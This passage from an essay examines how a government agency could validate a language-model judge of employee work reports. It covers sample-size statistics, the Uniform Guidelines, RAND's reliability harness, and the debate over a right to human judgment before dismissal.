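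The study also has to estimate what share of unacceptable performers the judge catches. If 2% of employees were unacceptable performers, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 60 of them. If the judge caught 54, the true share could plausibly be from 80% to 95%. If only 0.3% were unacceptable performers, the sample would include about nine, so the agency would have to add employees it already suspected of poor work and analyse them separately.

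At very low error rates, the experts' own mistakes start to matter. Suppose they wrongly pass six of the 60 unacceptable performers, and the judge flags five of those six. Those five correct flags would look wrongful and raise the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.35%. A second panel should therefore re-examine the disputed cases, mixed with randomly selected undisputed ones so that its members can't tell which verdicts are in doubt.

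### The Uniform Guidelines and the SIOP Principles

Since 1978, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have been the US government's main guidance on validating the tests that employers use for hiring, promotion and similar decisions. They recognise three kinds of evidence. Criterion-related evidence shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work. For a model judge, the comparison with the experts would provide this evidence. Content evidence shows that a test represents important parts of the job. Five bullets would probably provide weak content evidence, because they include little of what the engineer does at the gate. Construct evidence shows that a test measures an identifiable characteristic that matters for the job, such as initiative.

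On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department declared the Guidelines unlawful in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The Guidelines require an employer to validate a selection procedure if it disproportionately harms people of one race, sex or ethnic group. The Office argues that this requirement pressures employers into race-based decisions to avoid liability, and that the law requires only a rational connection between a practice and a valid business purpose. It also objects to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for criterion-related evidence, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence.

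OPM then removed the Guidelines from its personnel regulations but still required employment practices to be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the change took effect on 31 July and that the Guidelines remained valid in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

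The Justice Department's opinion concerns what the law may demand of employers, not what makes a measurement accurate. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. A model that judged employees only slightly better than chance might meet that standard and still wrongly flag thousands of people. The complaint about paperwork is more persuasive for a small firm than for an agency with 100,000 staff. Any serious study would record some of the "essential" items anyway, such as how the employer collected its performance data and how widely the scores varied.

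The opinion's concern about race-based decisions affects how an agency could respond to the study's group results. If an agency found more wrongful flags among Black employees and gave them a different threshold, it would be doing what the opinion condemns. It could instead correct the fault for everyone or stop using the judge. The Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the opinion "isn't a free pass" to stop monitoring selection tools.

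SIOP, the American society for psychologists who study work, publishes the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The Principles are a professional standard, not a regulation, so rescinding the Guidelines wouldn't affect them. The American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition in August 2018, and its text follows the testing Standards that supply the usual definition of validity. The Principles concern employee selection and predate model judges, so an agency would have to adapt them before using models to appraise existing staff.

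### RAND's tests for model judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research institute RAND that runs tests designed for language models. The software makes altered copies of texts and checks whether the judge responds correctly. The right-hand column shows how each test applies to work reports.

| Alteration | Correct response | Example for a work report |
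|---|---|---|
| Reversing the content so that the right verdict changes | A different verdict | "Inspected the gates" becomes "did not inspect the gates" |
| Adding or removing blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | The same verdict | The bullets have wider gaps between them |
| Paraphrasing | The same verdict | "Found no defects" becomes "saw nothing wrong" |
| Lengthening or shortening without changing the facts | The same verdict | One bullet becomes three sentences |
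| Making identical copies | The same verdict | The judge scores one report several times |
| Writing new texts for each level of a scale | The intended score | Five reports deserve scores from 1 to 5 |
| Editing a record of an AI agent's actions so that it breaks or meets a rule | A verdict that matches the edited record | No direct equivalent, though a tester could edit a case log in the same way |

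A person can accept, correct or reject each altered text before the judge sees it. Reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 agent records that the software had edited to break a rule, but they accepted the simpler alterations without changes.

Dev and colleagues tried the harness on several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and none did well on everything. They conclude that changes in layout cause more trouble than paraphrasing, but their results for student essays don't clearly support this. The harness counts a success when the judge's score matches the expected one, so a judge that disagrees with the expected mark fails even on an unaltered essay. Judges succeeded on identical copies only 37.5% of the time on average, and on the three layout tests 35%, 40% and 52.5% of the time. Many of the failures on the layout tests may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement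 about marks. An agency should have the judge score the original first, then measure how much each alteration changes the score.

Most of the tests used only ten texts. Llama 4 Maverick succeeded on all ten in one layout test, but that supports only a claim that its true success rate is about 74% or higher. It also wrongly reported a violation in one of 16 agent records that met the rules, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 26%. The harness is useful for finding faults with little effort, but an agency would have to run it on hundreds of its own reports to support a claim that the error rate is low.

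### How the burden rises with the use

| | Summarising for a supervisor | Flagging for review | Recommending dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | The full report | Experts' verdicts on the work file | Experts' verdicts on the work file, the grounds for removal and lighter options |
| Possible pass mark | Invented facts in under 1% of summaries, and an important omission in under 5% | Wrongful flags below 1% in each group | Wrongful recommendations below 0.1% in each group |
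| Smallest sample with no errors | 300 summaries to support the 1% claim | 300 adequate employees in each group | 3,000 adequate employees in each group |
| Further test | Supervisors reach similar ratings from the summary and the full report | A random set of unflagged employees gets the same review | Officials catch planted errors, and the stated reasons match the files |

Summaries are the easiest to validate because they can be checked against the full report. Two readers can list the report's important facts and see which ones the summary keeps. The agency should also give some supervisors the summary and others the full report, then compare their ratings. If employees who did confidential work get lower ratings from the supervisors who read the summary, the summary is affecting appraisals even though it contains no score.

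Flagging requires the whole study design, including the expensive reading of work files. The 2026 proposal for independently written prompts also recommends using the model only for easy cases or those with high-confidence ratings, and leaving the rest to people. An agency could let the judge clear reports that plainly meet the standards and send the others to supervisors. It would also have to check a sample of the cleared employees to detect any the judge should have flagged.

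Selective automation is much less suitable for dismissals, where a confident mistake does the most harm. Many occupations are also too small to provide 3,000 adequate employees. An agency could combine occupations, but it would have to assume that the judge works equally well for engineers and nurses, which the study is supposed to test.

### Whether passing would be enough

If a judge passes the strictest version of the study and proves more accurate and more consistent than the agency's supervisors, the best argument for using it is first that it would misjudge fewer people. If supervisors would wrongly recommend dismissing 1% of 98,000 adequate employees and the judge only 0.1%, keeping the supervisors would put 882 more people at risk of wrongful dismissal. Being able to talk to the supervisor who misjudged them would do little to make up for that. It is also unfair if two engineers do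 equally good work but only one faces dismissal because of a stricter supervisor.

The best reply is that an employee may have an explanation that no file contains. The engineer may have skipped an inspection because a manager said, without writing it down, to leave that dam alone. Somebody has to hear this, question the manager and decide whom to believe. Supporters of the model can answer that the agency could hold a hearing after the model makes its recommendation and keep most of the gain in accuracy. That seems right, but the study would then have to test the combined procedure, including how often officials reject sound recommendations.

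The opposing position is that a person has a right to be judged by someone who can listen and answer for the judgment, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. On this view, dismissal for poor work is an accusation by the government as well as a prediction about performance, and whoever makes the accusation should understand it, be open to persuasion and take responsibility if it is wrong. An official can testify about the reasons for a dismissal or face discipline for a reckless one, but nobody can hold a language model to account, even if it produces an apology.

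In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, expresses part of this concern, warning that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. But Burrows wants any screening device to be judged under civil rights law by whether it measures what the job requires. A sufficiently valid and transparent tool could meet that standard, whereas a right to human judgment would rule out letting even that tool decide alone.

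A strong objection to such a right is that many officials don't listen. An official who signs 200 recommendations in an afternoon can be blamed for them but has hardly judged each case. Employees might also prefer accuracy. An employee with a mortgage could reasonably choose the model after learning that supervisors make ten times as many mistakes. Defenders of the right can reply that careless officials are a reason to require real hearings, and that one employee's willingness to give up a hearing doesn't entitle the agency to take hearings away from everyone.

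Much of the disagreement depends on whether a hearing matters only because it prevents mistakes. If so, the agency could settle whether to hold hearings by having experts check decisions that officials made with and without hearing from the employee. Suppose hearings save 50 adequate employees but also lead officials to keep 200 unacceptable ones who argue well. Someone who cares only about outcomes would have to weigh those numbers and might drop the hearings, but someone who thinks the government owes people a hearing before dismissing them would still hold them. US law already requires that tenured public employees get a chance to reply, whatever the study finds.
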